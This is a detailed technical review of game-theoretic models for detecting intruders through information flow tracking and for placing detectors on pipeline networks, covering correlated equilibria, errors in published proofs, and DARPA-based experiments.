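For attacks with several stages, Moothedath and colleagues look for a correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium and easier to compute. A mediator draws a pair of strategies from a known probability distribution and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by ignoring the advice. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the two recommendations are independent.

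A local correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from changing a single choice at a single node, so a player might still gain by changing several choices at once. A single choice is the probability of a tag, a trap or one rule for the defender, and where to go next from one node in one stage for the attacker.

A local correlated equilibrium can leave the defender with a very bad strategy. Suppose the defender in the small example has no tags or traps, and the intruder always attacks along R1. Adding only a tag or only a trap at a would cost money and catch nobody. No single change helps the defender, and the attacker cannot do better either, so this is a local correlated equilibrium. It gives the defender −40, compared with −10 in the Nash equilibrium. Adding both a tag and a trap at a would raise the defender's payoff from −40 to 50.

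To compute a local correlated equilibrium, Moothedath and colleagues split the two players into many. The attacker becomes one player for each node in each stage, plus one who picks the entry point. The defender becomes a separate player for each possible tag, trap and rule at each node. If Λ is the total number of rules over all nodes, the number of players is

K = (M + 2)N + Λ + 1.

All the attacker's players receive the payoff U_A, and all the defender's players receive U_D. They play the game repeatedly, starting with equal probabilities for all their actions. In each round,

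1. every player draws an action from its current probabilities,
2. every player calculates, for each pair of actions r and s, how well it would have done in earlier rounds by playing s whenever it would have played r, and
3. the players shift probability towards the replacements that would have paid best.

The algorithm stops when the probabilities barely change. In this method, called internal regret minimisation, a player checks whether replacing one particular action with another would have helped, whereas the attacker's learning rule in the RSense analysis only compares past play with the best single route. If no player has much to gain from any such replacement, the record of past play is close to a correlated equilibrium of the game with K players. Since each of these players controls a single choice, the record is also close to a local correlated equilibrium of the original game.

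With probability at least 1 − ζ, the algorithm comes within ε of such an equilibrium after at most about

(16NK/ε²) × ln(NK/ζ)

payoff evaluations. Moothedath and colleagues describe this as quadratic in the number of nodes and linear in the number of stages. That is true if the total number of rules grows no faster than the number of nodes. If every node has N rules, as their model allows, Λ is N² and the bound grows with the cube of N.

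The bound is polynomial but can still be large. A game with 30 nodes, four stages and 30 rules per node has 1,081 players. If payoffs are scaled between 0 and 1, getting within 0.05 of an equilibrium with 95% certainty could take up to about 2.8 billion evaluations.

### The experiment

Moothedath and colleagues tested the algorithm on a staged attack from an exercise by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A red team, testers playing the attackers, spent three days trying to steal confidential business and personal data from a company. A system called RAIN recorded everything that happened on the machines, and the researchers used the first day's logs.

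That day's attack had four stages. First, a deceptive email led the victim to a website whose malicious advertisements exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser. Second, the intruders used common system tools to learn about running processes and the network. Third, they wrote a malicious program to disk and ran it to open a back door. Fourth, they sent data out through the back door.

The logs produced a graph with about 132,000 nodes and 2 million edges. Moothedath and colleagues reduced it by tracing information flows backwards and forwards from the known destinations of the attack, and between them. They then merged files in the same directory and connections that used the same network socket. The final graph had 30 nodes, including eight destinations and one entry point.

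This reduction relied on labels in the logs for the entry point and the destinations, which a defender would not have during an attack. The experiment therefore shows how the algorithm behaves on a small graph of an attack that analysts already understand, but not whether the method could pick out suspicious activity among 132,000 nodes.

The possible outcomes had the following payoffs:

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender, before costs |
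|---|---|---|
| Attacker leaves before completing a stage | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker completes stage 1 and leaves | 100 | −100 |
| Attacker completes stages 1 and 2 and leaves | 300 | −300 |
| Attacker completes stages 1 to 3 and leaves | 800 | −800 |
| Attacker completes all four stages | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| Defender catches the attacker | −2,000 | 2,000 |

An intruder who plans to complete all four stages should attack only if the total risk of being caught is below 50%. For one who plans to leave after the first stage, the risk must be below 4.8%.

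A tag or a trap at a node cost 50 times that node's share of the traffic, and each rule cost 50. Traffic was spread evenly over the nodes, so each tag or trap cost about 1.7, and the rules made up most of the cost of an inspection.

Before costs, the two payoffs in every row add up to zero. The costs depend only on the defender's choices, so by the earlier argument the game has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game. The model allows the two sides to value a catch or a theft differently, but the experiment did not test this.

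In the first test, both sides' average payoffs stabilised after a finite number of rounds. This supports the claim that the algorithm converges, but it gives little evidence of how good the resulting defence is, since even a defence with no tags or traps can be a local equilibrium.

In the second test, Moothedath and colleagues multiplied all of the defender's costs by 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 3, 6 and 10. The defender's payoff fell as costs rose. They explain that the defender must either accept higher costs for the same protection or use fewer tags and traps, which lets more attacks succeed. They describe the fall at higher costs as exponential, but seven settings are too few to establish its shape.

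They did not compare the algorithm with any other defence. One obvious alternative is to inspect the single entry point all the time. If only the rule for that entry point matters, as in their single-stage analysis, this costs about 53 and catches every attack. The defender could then guarantee a payoff of about −53 at the original costs, or about −533 at ten times those costs. Any Nash equilibrium must give the defender at least that much, but a local correlated equilibrium may give less.

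## Does the flow-tracking payoff have diminishing returns? Checks and later versions, 2018 to 2024

In the 2018 flow-tracking game, the payoff lacks the diminishing returns that double greedy needs to guarantee a defence at least half as good as the best one. Tags and traps are complements, because neither catches an attacker without the other. Treating a tag and a trap as a single item restores diminishing returns, but the guarantee stays weak because an undetected attack gives the defender a large negative payoff. Later versions of the game changed what the defender controls and which errors the tracker can make.

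### Where the proof fails

Suppose every attack passes through a single node, where the defender always checks the rules, tags with probability x and sets a trap with probability y. The defender then catches an attack with probability xy. Raising both x and y from 0 to 1/2 adds 1/4 to that probability, and raising both from 1/2 to 1 adds 3/4.

Moothedath and colleagues divide each probability into steps. They state that adding one step of every control at a node gains at least as much for a smaller defence as for a larger one that contains it. The example contradicts this when each control has two steps. Its payoff also fails the standard definition of submodularity, which adds one item at a time, because a full tag gains nothing without a trap but catches every attack with one. Costs are the same on both sides of the inequality, so they cancel.

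If the rules are also optional, the gap is much wider. With 30 rules, as in the 2018 experiment, raising all 32 probabilities from 0 to 1/2 catches about one attack in four billion, while raising them from 1/2 to 1 catches nearly all the rest.

The error in the proof is a change of sign. Let P be the product of all the probabilities at a node, and P⁺ the same product after each probability rises by one step of size 1/Z. If the attack visits the node once, the gain P⁺ − P grows as the defence grows, because each step multiplies larger factors, but the proof requires the gain to shrink. One line correctly raises the probabilities by 1/Z, but the next lowers them by 1/Z, and the final inequality holds only with the wrong sign. Sahabandu's dissertation, which came out three years after the journal version, repeats both the claim and the change of sign.

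Returns increase within each node, but the proof is right that they diminish between nodes. If one node already catches many of the attacks on a path, a second node on that path has fewer left to catch.

### Two repairs

The payoff has diminishing returns if the defender chooses only one kind of control. With the traps and rules fixed, the chance of a catch at a node is a constant times the tagging probability, as for an unreliable monitor. A defender could alternate between improving the tags with the traps fixed and improving the traps with the tags fixed, but this method would never add either control if the defender started with no tags or traps.

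A better repair is to treat the tag, the trap and the rules at a node as one bundle, which the defender either uses or omits. If d_i is the probability of using the bundle at node i, an attack escapes with probability ∏(1 − d_i) over the nodes on its path. Bundles work like ordinary monitors and their costs are additive, so the payoff is submodular. If no path visits a node twice, the payoff is also linear in each d_i, so the defender can best respond to a fixed attacker without randomising. With 30 nodes, the defender chooses from 30 bundles instead of 9,600 probability steps.

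Bundling also saves money. If a tag and a trap cost the same, the cheapest way to catch a quarter of attacks with separate random draws is to use each half of the time. With a single draw for both, the defender needs to use each only a quarter of the time.

With separate draws, the game may not have a Nash equilibrium. One example is a single node with free rules, where a tag and a trap cost 5 each and the other payoffs are those of the earlier single-stage example. The defender then gains 100 by catching an attack instead of missing it, and the attacker is indifferent about attacking when the catch rate is 30%. Moothedath and colleagues calculate the defender's probabilities by requiring that no change to a single control helps. Here the defender uses the tag and the trap 55% of the time each, and the attacker attacks 9.1% of the time. But this defence costs 5.5 on average and gains only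 2.7, so the defender would do better to drop both controls.

In this example, with separate draws, the defender's best response to any attack rate is to use both controls all the time or not at all. The attacker would stay away in the first case and always attack in the second, so neither is an equilibrium. With a single draw, the defender can use both controls together 30% of the time while the attacker attacks 10% of the time, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

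The bundle repair relies on the 2018 model's assumption that the tag and the trap must be at the same node. In a real tracker the tag travels with the data, so a tag at one node complements a trap further along the path. One trap can work with several tags, so the total cost of these tag-trap pairs is no longer the sum of their separate costs.

### Half of what?

Even for a submodular payoff, double greedy guarantees half the optimum only if payoffs are nonnegative. In the experiment, the defender loses 2,000 when an attacker completes all four stages and gains at most 2,000 for a catch. If defence costs are ignored, adding 2,000 to every payoff makes them all nonnegative, and double greedy then reaches at least half of the raised optimum. Subtracting the 2,000 again leaves a guarantee of 1,000 less than half the original optimum, which is at most 0 because the original optimum is at most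 2,000.

The sharper form of the double-greedy bound depends only on the payoffs of the optimal, empty and full placements. Against an attacker who always completes all four stages, the empty placement has a payoff of −2,000. In the model as written, the full placement checks 30 rules at each of 30 nodes and costs about 45,100, which lowers the bound to about −11,000.

Bundles give better numbers if each contains only the rule for the experiment's single entry point. The full placement then costs 1,600, and the bound is 573. This is a valid guarantee, but it is only 29% of the best possible payoff of about 1,947.

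Without bundles, double greedy can do badly even if no payoff is negative. Suppose a catch gains 10 and requires a tag, a trap and 30 rules, and each of these 32 controls costs 4. Adding the tag to the empty placement lowers the payoff by 4, and removing it from the full placement lowers the payoff by 6, so the algorithm keeps the tag. It keeps every other control too, for a total cost of 128 and a gain of 10. Adding 124 to every payoff makes them all nonnegative. The algorithm's placement is then worth 6, while the empty placement is worth 124.

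### The attacker's shortest path

Moothedath and colleagues make a smaller error in the attacker's shortest-path search, where they use lengths of d_i instead of −ln(1 − d_i). For small probabilities the two are nearly equal, but for larger ones the search can choose the wrong path:

| Path | Chance of escape | Length using d | Length using −ln(1 − d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node with d = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
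| Two nodes with d = 0.28 each | 0.518 | 0.56 | 0.657 |

This can reduce the attacker's chance of escape by up to 1/e, or about 37 percentage points. For example, a node that catches every attack has length 1, while 100 nodes that each catch 1.01% of attacks have a total length of 1.01. The search would pick the shorter path, where capture is certain, over one with a 36% chance of escape. A defence tested against such an attacker would look more effective than it is. Sahabandu's dissertation corrects the lengths, but both it and the paper compare only paths that reach a destination. They leave out the option of staying away, which gives the attacker a payoff of 0 and can be better than any of those paths.

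Both texts also run the search on a needlessly large graph. Each state records the attacker's position and stage, and whether the current node has a tag, a trap and each of the rules. With 30 nodes, four stages and one entry point, there are about 515 billion states. The attacker cannot see the defender's settings, so only the probability d_i matters, and 120 states are enough, one for each pair of node and stage. If there are several entry points, the search must run once for each, because the rules depend on where the data came in.

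This shortcut assumes the defender makes a new random draw each time the intruder visits a node. If the draw stayed fixed, an intruder who had passed a node safely could return to it without risk, and the search would have to keep track of the nodes already visited.

### The experiment has an exact solution

None of these errors directly affects the 2018 experiment, because its learning algorithm doesn't compute either best response. But the experiment's game has the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum game and is simple enough to solve by hand.

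Suppose again that the defender uses bundles with one rule each, so inspecting a node costs about 53. In one equilibrium, the defender inspects the entry point half the time. The attacker tries to complete all four stages 1.3% of the time and otherwise stays away. A full attack is then worth 0.5 × 2,000 − 0.5 × 2,000 = 0 to the attacker, and a shorter one is worth less than 0. An inspection gains the defender 4,000 when there is an attack, or about 53 on average, which equals its cost.

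The defender's payoff in this equilibrium is about −27, compared with −53 for always inspecting the entry point. Moothedath and colleagues could have used such a benchmark to judge the defence their algorithm found.

### Several attackers and limited memory

*Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games for Simultaneous Detection of Multiple Attackers* (Sahabandu, Moothedath and colleagues, 2019) removed the complements by fixing the tags. The tracker tags all data from vulnerable entry points, and the defender chooses only which flows to analyse and how.

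The game has K attackers with different skills and targets. At any time the defender sees W tagged flows, of which K are malicious, but cannot tell which. Each attacker requires a different type of analysis. Coarse analysis is enough to find ordinary criminals, while state-sponsored intruders require a finer one that uses more memory. If p_ik is the probability that the defender analyses flow i for attacker k, and C_ik is the memory this takes at the flow's current location, the defender must keep

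Σ_i Σ_k p_ik × C_ik ≤ M,

where M is the available memory. This limits only the average use, so a single random draw can still exceed it.

The defender's payoff includes no penalty for using memory within the limit, so it is monotone, meaning that more analysis never lowers it. Sahabandu and colleagues state that finding the defender's best response is NP-hard, by a reduction from a version of set cover, but they omit the proof.

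They then show that the payoff is DR-submodular, where DR stands for diminishing returns. DR-submodularity extends submodularity from sets to continuous quantities such as probabilities. A function is DR-submodular if raising one coordinate by a fixed amount never adds more to its value when any of the coordinates, including that one, start higher. In the small example with sites a, b and c, suppose the defender decides independently whether to watch each site and never watches b. Raising the probability of watching a from 0 to 0.5 then adds 0.25 to the catch rate if the defender never watches c, but only 0.10 if the defender always watches c.

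A smooth function has diminishing returns exactly when none of its second derivatives is positive. The 2018 payoff fails this test because the chance of a catch contains the product xy, whose mixed derivative is 1. In the 2019 game, the probability that an attack escapes is a product of terms of the form 1 − p, so raising one p makes the others matter less.

Sahabandu and colleagues check only the mixed derivatives, between two different probabilities. This is not enough in general, since the function x² has no mixed derivatives but has increasing returns. Their conclusion is still correct, because the chance of escape is linear in each probability that appears once on a path and convex in each that appears more often. The proof also assumes that catching an attacker is worth at least as much to the defender as scaring one off.

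Their algorithm is in the same family as the one in EQUATOR and raises the probabilities from 0 in small steps. The theorem they cite guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, apart from a small error, but they print the inequality backwards in their proposition.

This guarantee has the same problem with negative payoffs as the one from 2018. It applies to the improvement over having no defence, so the payoff is at least

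(1 − 1/e) × F(O) + F(0)/e,

where F(O) is the best possible payoff and F(0) the payoff without any analysis. In their experiment, the two attackers cost the defender 100 and 200 if they succeed, so F(0) is −300 if neither gives up. If the best possible payoff were 150, the guarantee would be −16.

The theorem also allows a large error from taking finite steps. This error depends on how quickly the slope of the payoff can change, and the paper gives an upper limit on that rate. With 30 nodes and a second attacker who never gives up, the limit allows an error of more than 16,000 after 100 steps, although all payoffs lie between −300 and 300. The algorithm probably does much better in practice, but the theorem does not show this.

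The defender's strategy is also very large, because it contains separate probabilities for every combination of flow positions. With 30 nodes, two attackers and three harmless flows, there are about 28 million combinations. Each step takes time proportional to the number of choices the defender has, which grows exponentially with the number of flows.

For the attackers, Sahabandu and colleagues use a shortest-path search with the correct logarithmic lengths. The risk at a node depends on where the other flows are, so they average it over those positions. Their formula for this average sums over all possible previous positions without weighting them by probability. The resulting risk can exceed 1, and then the logarithm is undefined.

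The test ran the defender's algorithm on a 30-node graph from the same recorded attack as in 2018. One attacker collected information about the system, and the other installed a back door to steal data. Detecting the second attacker took more memory at every node. The test used memory limits of 5, 6, 8 and 10, and for a given limit the second attacker was more likely to succeed. It included no comparison with the best possible defence or with a simpler rule. The attackers' strategies were fixed, so the test covers a best response, not an equilibrium.

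### Detection errors

All of these models assume that an analysis always gives the right answer. In practice, rules against buffer overflows, which write data past the end of a program's memory, are accurate, but rules against attacks on web applications can miss intruders or raise false alarms. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2020) includes both kinds of error in a stochastic game, in which chance partly determines what happens after each move.

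The defender again watches W tagged flows, but exactly one is malicious. Both players see where all the flows are, but only the attacker knows which one is malicious. In each turn, the defender may analyse one flow at a cost that depends on the node. The analysis misses a malicious flow with probability FN, the false-negative rate, and raises a false alarm on a harmless one with probability FP, the false-positive rate. A false alarm ends the game and counts as a full success for the attacker, because the defender has stopped the wrong flow. If the game continues, the attacker moves to a neighbouring node or gives up, and the harmless flows move at random. The attacker never visits a node twice, so the game lasts at most 2N turns on a graph with N nodes.

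An earlier version discounted future payoffs, which led to a nonlinear optimisation problem. According to Sahabandu, a test on recorded data ended at a local optimum with an objective value of 0.689, whereas an exact equilibrium would have a value of 0. The 2020 version drops the discounting and returns to minimum cuts.

In 2024, Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues published the journal version under the same title. They state that the minimum-cut theorem of 2018 also holds in this game, so that the defender inspects only one node on each attack path. If the cut has r nodes, the defender should inspect each with probability

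q = 1/min{W, r}.

This formula is based on the idea that up to min{W, r} flows can be at cut nodes at once, and the defender can analyse only one of them. It does not depend on the payoffs, the costs or the error rates.

But the defender can see how many flows are there. Suppose W = 3 and r = 2, so q is 0.5. Two flows have dropped out, and the third arrives at a cut node. If the attacker has not given up, the third flow must be malicious. With payoffs of ±1,000 and a miss rate of 20%, analysing it every time instead of half the time gains the defender 800, before the cost of the extra analysis. If that cost is low, q = 0.5 is not a best response.

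The proof also treats repeated inspections incorrectly. It applies the miss rate only once per path, so with a 20% miss rate, two inspections that are certain to take place catch 80% of attacks. In the game, each inspection has its own 20% chance of missing, so the two together catch 96%. Inspecting a path twice can therefore be worthwhile, contrary to the theorem.

### Minimum cuts in practice

Moothedath and colleagues tested the minimum cut on another attack from a DARPA exercise, in which intruders used stolen login details to copy sensitive files. The graph had 299 nodes and 6,398 edges, and 17 of the nodes were enough to capture all 13 attack paths. The minimum cut consisted of sudo, a program that runs commands with another user's rights, and a database of login sessions.

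With W = 3, they simulated 1,000 attacks per setting, choosing one of the 13 paths at random for each. The defender gained 1,000 for catching an attacker and lost 1,000 for a successful attack, and the attacker's payoffs were the reverse. Without detection errors, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 reduced the defender's average payoff from −19 to −637. This is close to 2,000q − 1,000, the payoff implied by the catch rate alone, so the result mainly confirms that inspecting more often catches more attackers.

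A second test compared the minimum cut with a more expensive cut and with a set of nodes that is not a cut. Before costs, each pair of payoffs adds up to zero. The cost of the defence is therefore minus the sum of the two reported payoffs, and the attacker's payoff determines the catch rate:

| False alarms | Nodes inspected | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff | Cost of defence | Catch rate |
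|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minimum cut | −19 | 12 | 7 | 49% |
| None | Other cut | −446 | 84 | 362 | 46% |
| None | Not a cut | −1,751 | 306 | 1,445 | 35% |
| 20% | Minimum cut | −101 | 94 | 7 | 45% |
| 20% | Other cut | −915 | 698 | 217 | 15% |
| 20% | Not a cut | −1,545 | 876 | 669 | 6% |

The miss rate is 0 in all rows. Without false alarms, the minimum cut's advantage is mainly that it uses fewer resources, and the other cut catches almost as many attacks. With false alarms, the difference in catch rates is much larger. Many harmless flows pass through busy nodes, and a single false alarm is enough for the attacker to win. But the simulated attacker chose paths at random and did not respond to the defence, so these simulations do not test whether the strategies form an equilibrium.

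In a third test, Moothedath and colleagues compared the minimum cut with a set of expert rules on the path the intruders had taken. The expert rules led to inspections at nodes 16, 17 and 2, in that order, while the minimum cut led to an inspection only at node 2. The miss rate was 20%, and there were no false alarms. The defender gained 1 for a catch and lost 1 for a successful attack, and each inspection reduced the payoff by c times the node's share of all traffic. This share was 16.7% at node 16, 1.6% at node 17 and 0.6% at node 2.

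The expert rules did better when c was low, and the minimum cut did better when c was high. If the defender stops after a catch, the payoffs follow directly from these numbers. They also show that a third option, inspecting nodes 17 and 2, would have been better than both over most of the range tested:

| Nodes inspected | Catch rate | Payoff at c = 1 | Payoff at c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (minimum cut) | 80% | 0.59 | 0.57 |
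| 16, 17 and 2 (expert rules) | 99.2% | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| 17 and 2 | 96% | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The third option beats the expert rules if c is above about 0.4, and it beats the minimum cut if c is below about 28. The highest value of c in the test was 10. Node 16 is too busy to be worth inspecting for most prices, but a second inspection at a quiet node costs little and catches most of the attacks that the first misses.

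### Cycles and trade-offs

Defenders often don't know the error rates in advance, so Sahabandu developed reinforcement learning methods, which improve a strategy by trial and error. Weininger, Grover and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guaranteed Trade-Offs in Dynamic Information Flow Tracking Games* that the results of earlier learning methods can be arbitrarily imprecise. Their algorithm gives a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning its answer is within a chosen margin of the true value with a chosen high probability.

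They also use several rewards instead of a single payoff. In the earlier games, the defender has to decide how many inspections a caught intruder is worth, and the results can depend heavily on this choice, as the comparison with the expert rules shows. With separate rewards for detection and resource use, the defender can ask which catch rates they can achieve within a given budget.

Their model also allows graphs with cycles, which are common in computer systems, for example when a program reads a file, changes it and reads it again. The minimum-cut model excludes cycles because its proof that an equilibrium exists relies on the limit of 2N turns, which requires that the attacker never return to a node. Moothedath and colleagues argue that a stealthy intruder would avoid unnecessary steps, and that a defender can remove cycles by creating a new copy of a node when information flows into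 it. This keeps track of what influenced what, but it makes the graph larger.

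## Inspection games and placement by game value, 2017 to 2026

*Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) covers gas and water networks, where a saboteur may damage several pipes at once, unlike the intruder in the flow-tracking game, who moves one node at a time. Inspectors move a few detectors around the network from day to day. Dahan, Sela and Amin built a near-optimal mixed strategy from the solutions of two smaller problems, so they didn't have to search through every placement.

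### Covers and packings

In their game, a detector placed at a site watches a known set of components, such as pipes, and never misses an attack on them. The defender places k detectors, and the attacker hits several components at once. The defender gains 1 for each detected attack, and the attacker gains 1 for each undetected attack. These payoffs don't add up to zero, but subtracting the number of attacks from the defender's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing its Nash equilibria.

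A set cover is a set of sites that together watch every component. A set packing is a set of components chosen so that no site watches more than one of them. Let n be the size of the smallest cover and m the size of the largest packing. In the small example, with routes as components, {a, b} is the smallest cover and {R1, R4} is a largest packing, so n and m are both 2. In general, m is at most n, because a cover must include a different site for each component in the packing.

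If k is smaller than n and the attacker makes at most m attacks, the share of attacks that the defender detects in equilibrium is between k/n and k/m (or 1, if k/m is larger than 1). Each side can secure one of these bounds:

- The defender arranges the n sites of a smallest cover in a circle, picks a random starting point and watches k consecutive sites. Each site then has a detector with probability k/n. Every component has at least one of these sites watching it, so each attack fails with at least that probability.
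- The attacker hits each of the m components of a largest packing with equal probability. Each detector watches at most one of them, so k detectors catch at most a share k/m of the attacks on average.

With one monitor in the small example, both bounds are 1/2, and the defender chooses a or b with equal probability. Washburn and Wood's checkpoint game with perfect detection is another special case, in which the smallest cover is a minimum cut and the largest packing is the largest set of paths that share no road. The cut and the set of paths always have the same size.

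The bounds can also be far apart. Suppose the attacker has three routes: R2, R3 and a new route that passes both a and b. The defender still needs two sites to watch every route, but any two routes share a site, so the largest packing contains only one route. With one monitor, the bounds are 50% and 100%, and the actual rate is 67%. This is because a monitor at a random site watches each route with probability 2/3, and an attacker who picks a random route meets the monitor with probability 2/3 wherever it is.

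If the attacker makes at most m attacks, the detection rate does not depend on the number of attacks, and the defender can compute an optimal strategy as if there were only one. With more than m attacks, this can fail. Suppose a detector can monitor ten pipes from one site or a single pipe from another. A defender with one detector should choose the site by coin toss against one attack, but should always monitor the ten pipes against three. At most one of the three attacks then gets through, compared with an average of 1.5 under the coin toss.

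### How many detectors a network needs

A utility can also use the bounds to decide how many detectors to buy. To detect a share α of attacks, αn detectors (rounded up) are enough, and αm (rounded up) are necessary. For a pipeline network with 23 nodes and 34 pipes, Dahan and colleagues found n = 4 and m = 3. For a target of 75%, both formulas give three, so three is the minimum number of detectors needed.

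Finding a smallest cover or a largest packing is NP-hard, but modern solvers managed both on 13 water networks, taking at most 69 seconds for either problem. Four of the networks show the range of results for a 75% target:

| Pipes | Smallest cover | Largest packing | Detectors used | Most that could be unnecessary | Largest possible loss in detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
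| 940 | 30 | 28 | 23 | 2 | 6.7% |
| 14,822 | 361 | 352 | 271 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 25,484 | 52 | 50 | 39 | 1 | 3.8% |

The last column compares the circle strategy with an equilibrium strategy that uses the same number of detectors. Cover and packing had the same size in six of the 13 networks, so the method is exact for those six. The possible loss averaged 2.2% over all 13 networks according to the paper's table, although its text gives 2.7%.

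To close the remaining gap, a defender can start from the circle strategy and add best responses one at a time, a method called column generation. Finding each best response requires solving a weighted maximum coverage problem. The resulting strategy may mix many more placements than the n used by the circle strategy, which may make it harder for inspectors to schedule.

### Detectors that miss attacks

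If all detectors miss the same known share of attacks, both bounds shrink by the same factor. But reliability often depends on location. Infrared cameras, for example, work less well over buried pipelines. In Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, a detector at site v catches an attack on any component it watches with probability p_v, independently of other detectors. The defender minimises the expected number of undetected attacks,

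Σ_e ρ_e × ∏ (1 − p_v),

where ρ_e is the probability that the attacker hits component e and the product runs over the detectors that watch e.

This sum depends on how often the attacker hits each component but not on which components it hits together, so one number per component is enough to describe the attacker's strategy. The linear program for the equilibrium therefore has one more constraint than there are components. It still has a variable for every placement, so Bahamondes and Dahan use column generation and find each best response with an integer program. They prove that the best-response problem is NP-hard even when there is a single attack, all detectors are equally reliable and each component can be monitored from at most two sites.

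Minimizing misses is harder to approximate than maximizing catches. If the best placement misses 1% of attacks and another misses 2%, the second catches about 99% as many attacks as the best but misses twice as many. With perfect detectors, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the minimum number of misses unless P = NP, because it would have to find a placement with no misses whenever one exists.

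Reverse greedy, one method for imperfect detectors, starts with a detector at every site and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lets the fewest additional attacks through, until k are left. In the small example with two perfect monitors and the original attack probabilities, it removes c first and ends with {a, b}, the optimum that ordinary greedy selection misses. If only one monitor is available, it goes on to remove a or b and catches 50% of attacks, although c alone would catch 60%.

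Reverse greedy misses at most 1/(1 − κ) times as many attacks as the best placement, where κ is the curvature of the defender's payoff. Bahamondes and Dahan bound this factor by 1/(1 − p)^d, where p is the highest detection probability and d is the largest number of sites that watch the same component. The exponent can be lowered to d − 1, because a site overlaps with at most d − 1 others on any component. In the small example, d is 2. If every monitor there misses half of the attacks, the published bound is 4 and the sharper bound is 2.

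Ordinary greedy selection has a weaker guarantee. The number of attacks it misses is at most a weighted average of the fewest misses possible and the total number of attacks. At κ = 0.5, the weights are 79% on the minimum and 21% on the total.

### From best responses to a whole plan

An approximate best response gives an approximate equilibrium. Suppose an algorithm always finds a placement with at most α times the minimum number of misses, and column generation stops when this placement no longer improves the plan. Let z be the most attacks that can get through under the current plan, and v the number that get through in equilibrium. Some placement lets at most v attacks through against the attacker's current strategy, so the algorithm's placement lets at most αv through. When column generation stops, the algorithm's placement also lets at least z through, so z is at most αv.

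Column generation may need exponentially many rounds. A learning method like RSense avoids this, but the standard version would need a weight for every combination of targets. Bahamondes and Dahan instead update the probability of attacking each component, then correct these probabilities so that none exceeds 1 and they add up to the number of attacks. If there are two attacks on four components and the update gives 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the correction multiplies all four by 5/6 to get 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. It caps at 1 any value that would still be above 1 after scaling. The correction takes time proportional to the number of components.

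They tested these methods on ten gas networks in Europe and the United States. The detectors were drones with infrared cameras that covered all pipelines within 50 km of a site, with detection probabilities drawn at random between 0.5 and 1. The attacker could hit 2% of the pipelines. The table shows five of the networks, with errors measured as the percentage increase in undetected attacks over the equilibrium:

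| Network | Detectors | Attacks | Undetected in equilibrium | Exact method | Column generation with greedy | Greedy error | Reverse greedy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 13 | 3 | 1.68 | 1.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.00% | 1.13% |
| Louisiana | 11 | 54 | 39.67 | 209 s | 33 s | 0.79% | 1.39% |
| Texas | 30 | 136 | 106.32 | 4,826 s | 508 s | 0.41% | 0.44% |
| Italy | 21 | 7 | 4.01 | 9,601 s | 2.6 s | 1.44% | 4.91% |
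| Germany | 23 | 18 | 12.85 | 22,569 s | 24 s | 0.93% | 3.07% |

In eight of the ten networks, the detectors could cover at least 80% of the pipelines at once. Even so, between 56% and 78% of attacks went undetected, probably because the attacker concentrated on pipelines that were hard to cover.

Ordinary greedy selection did better than reverse greedy on every network, despite its weaker guarantee. The bound for reverse greedy is too loose to be informative here. With hundreds of sites, the highest detection probability is almost certainly above 0.98, so if two sites watch the same pipeline, the bound allows at least 50 times the minimum number of misses. By comparison, the largest error in the tests was 6.6%.

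The learning method was better suited to large numbers of detectors. On the French network, its running time stayed roughly constant as Bahamondes and Dahan added detectors, while column generation's rose. But the learning method's plans mixed about 6,000 placements, compared with 91 for the exact method.

### Components of unequal importance

The circle strategy treats all components alike. In *Strategic Monitoring of Networked Systems with Heterogeneous Security Levels* (2023), Milošević, Dahan and colleagues gave each component a security level between 0 and 1, which represents the effort an attacker needs to compromise it. A sensor monitoring the component raises this level to 1. The defender randomises over placements of k sensors to maximise the lowest expected level.

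Equivalently, an attack on an unwatched component costs the defender w, which is 1 minus its security level, and the defender minimises the largest expected loss. Take a packing T with more than k components, and let W be the sum of 1/w over them. An attacker can choose each component in T with probability 1/(w × W). Each unwatched component then contributes exactly 1/W to the expected loss, because its lower probability offsets its higher cost. At most k components of T have a sensor watching them, so the loss is at least

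(|T| − k)/W.

In the small example with one monitor, suppose an undetected attack causes a loss of 1 on R1 and 0.5 on the other routes. For the packing {R1, R4}, W is 1 + 2 = 3, so the expected loss is at least 1/3. The defender can hold it to 1/3 by watching a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3, which makes the expected loss 1/3 on R1, R3 and R4, and 1/6 on R2.

For larger networks, Milošević and colleagues first use an integer program to find the probability of watching each site, judging a site by its most vulnerable component. The program leaves out sites whose components are already secure enough. A second algorithm turns the probabilities into a mix of placements, with at most one more placement than there are sites in use. A third step finds the packing that gives the tightest bound on how far the plan can be from the optimum.

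On a Kentucky water network with 496 pipes and randomly assigned security levels, the plans were 3.6% below the optimum on average. They used at most 20 sites, while those from column generation and the learning method used up to 180. On a power system model with 3,037 possible sensor positions, the method found the exact optimum for all six budgets, from 50 to 300 sensors. It took 39 seconds on average according to the results table, but 29 according to the text. Column generation reached its ten-minute limit with 100 or more sensors, and with 300 its plan was 24% below the optimum. The learning method came within 0.4% of the optimum but took 393 seconds on average.

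### Hide-and-seek with different valuations

The method of Milošević and colleagues is exact when no component can be monitored from more than one site. The game then resembles hide-and-seek, in which one player hides objects and the other searches a limited number of places. Bahamondes and Dahan describe their 2023 solution for a version in which each place has a limited capacity and its own detection probability. The solution time grows with the square of the number of places.

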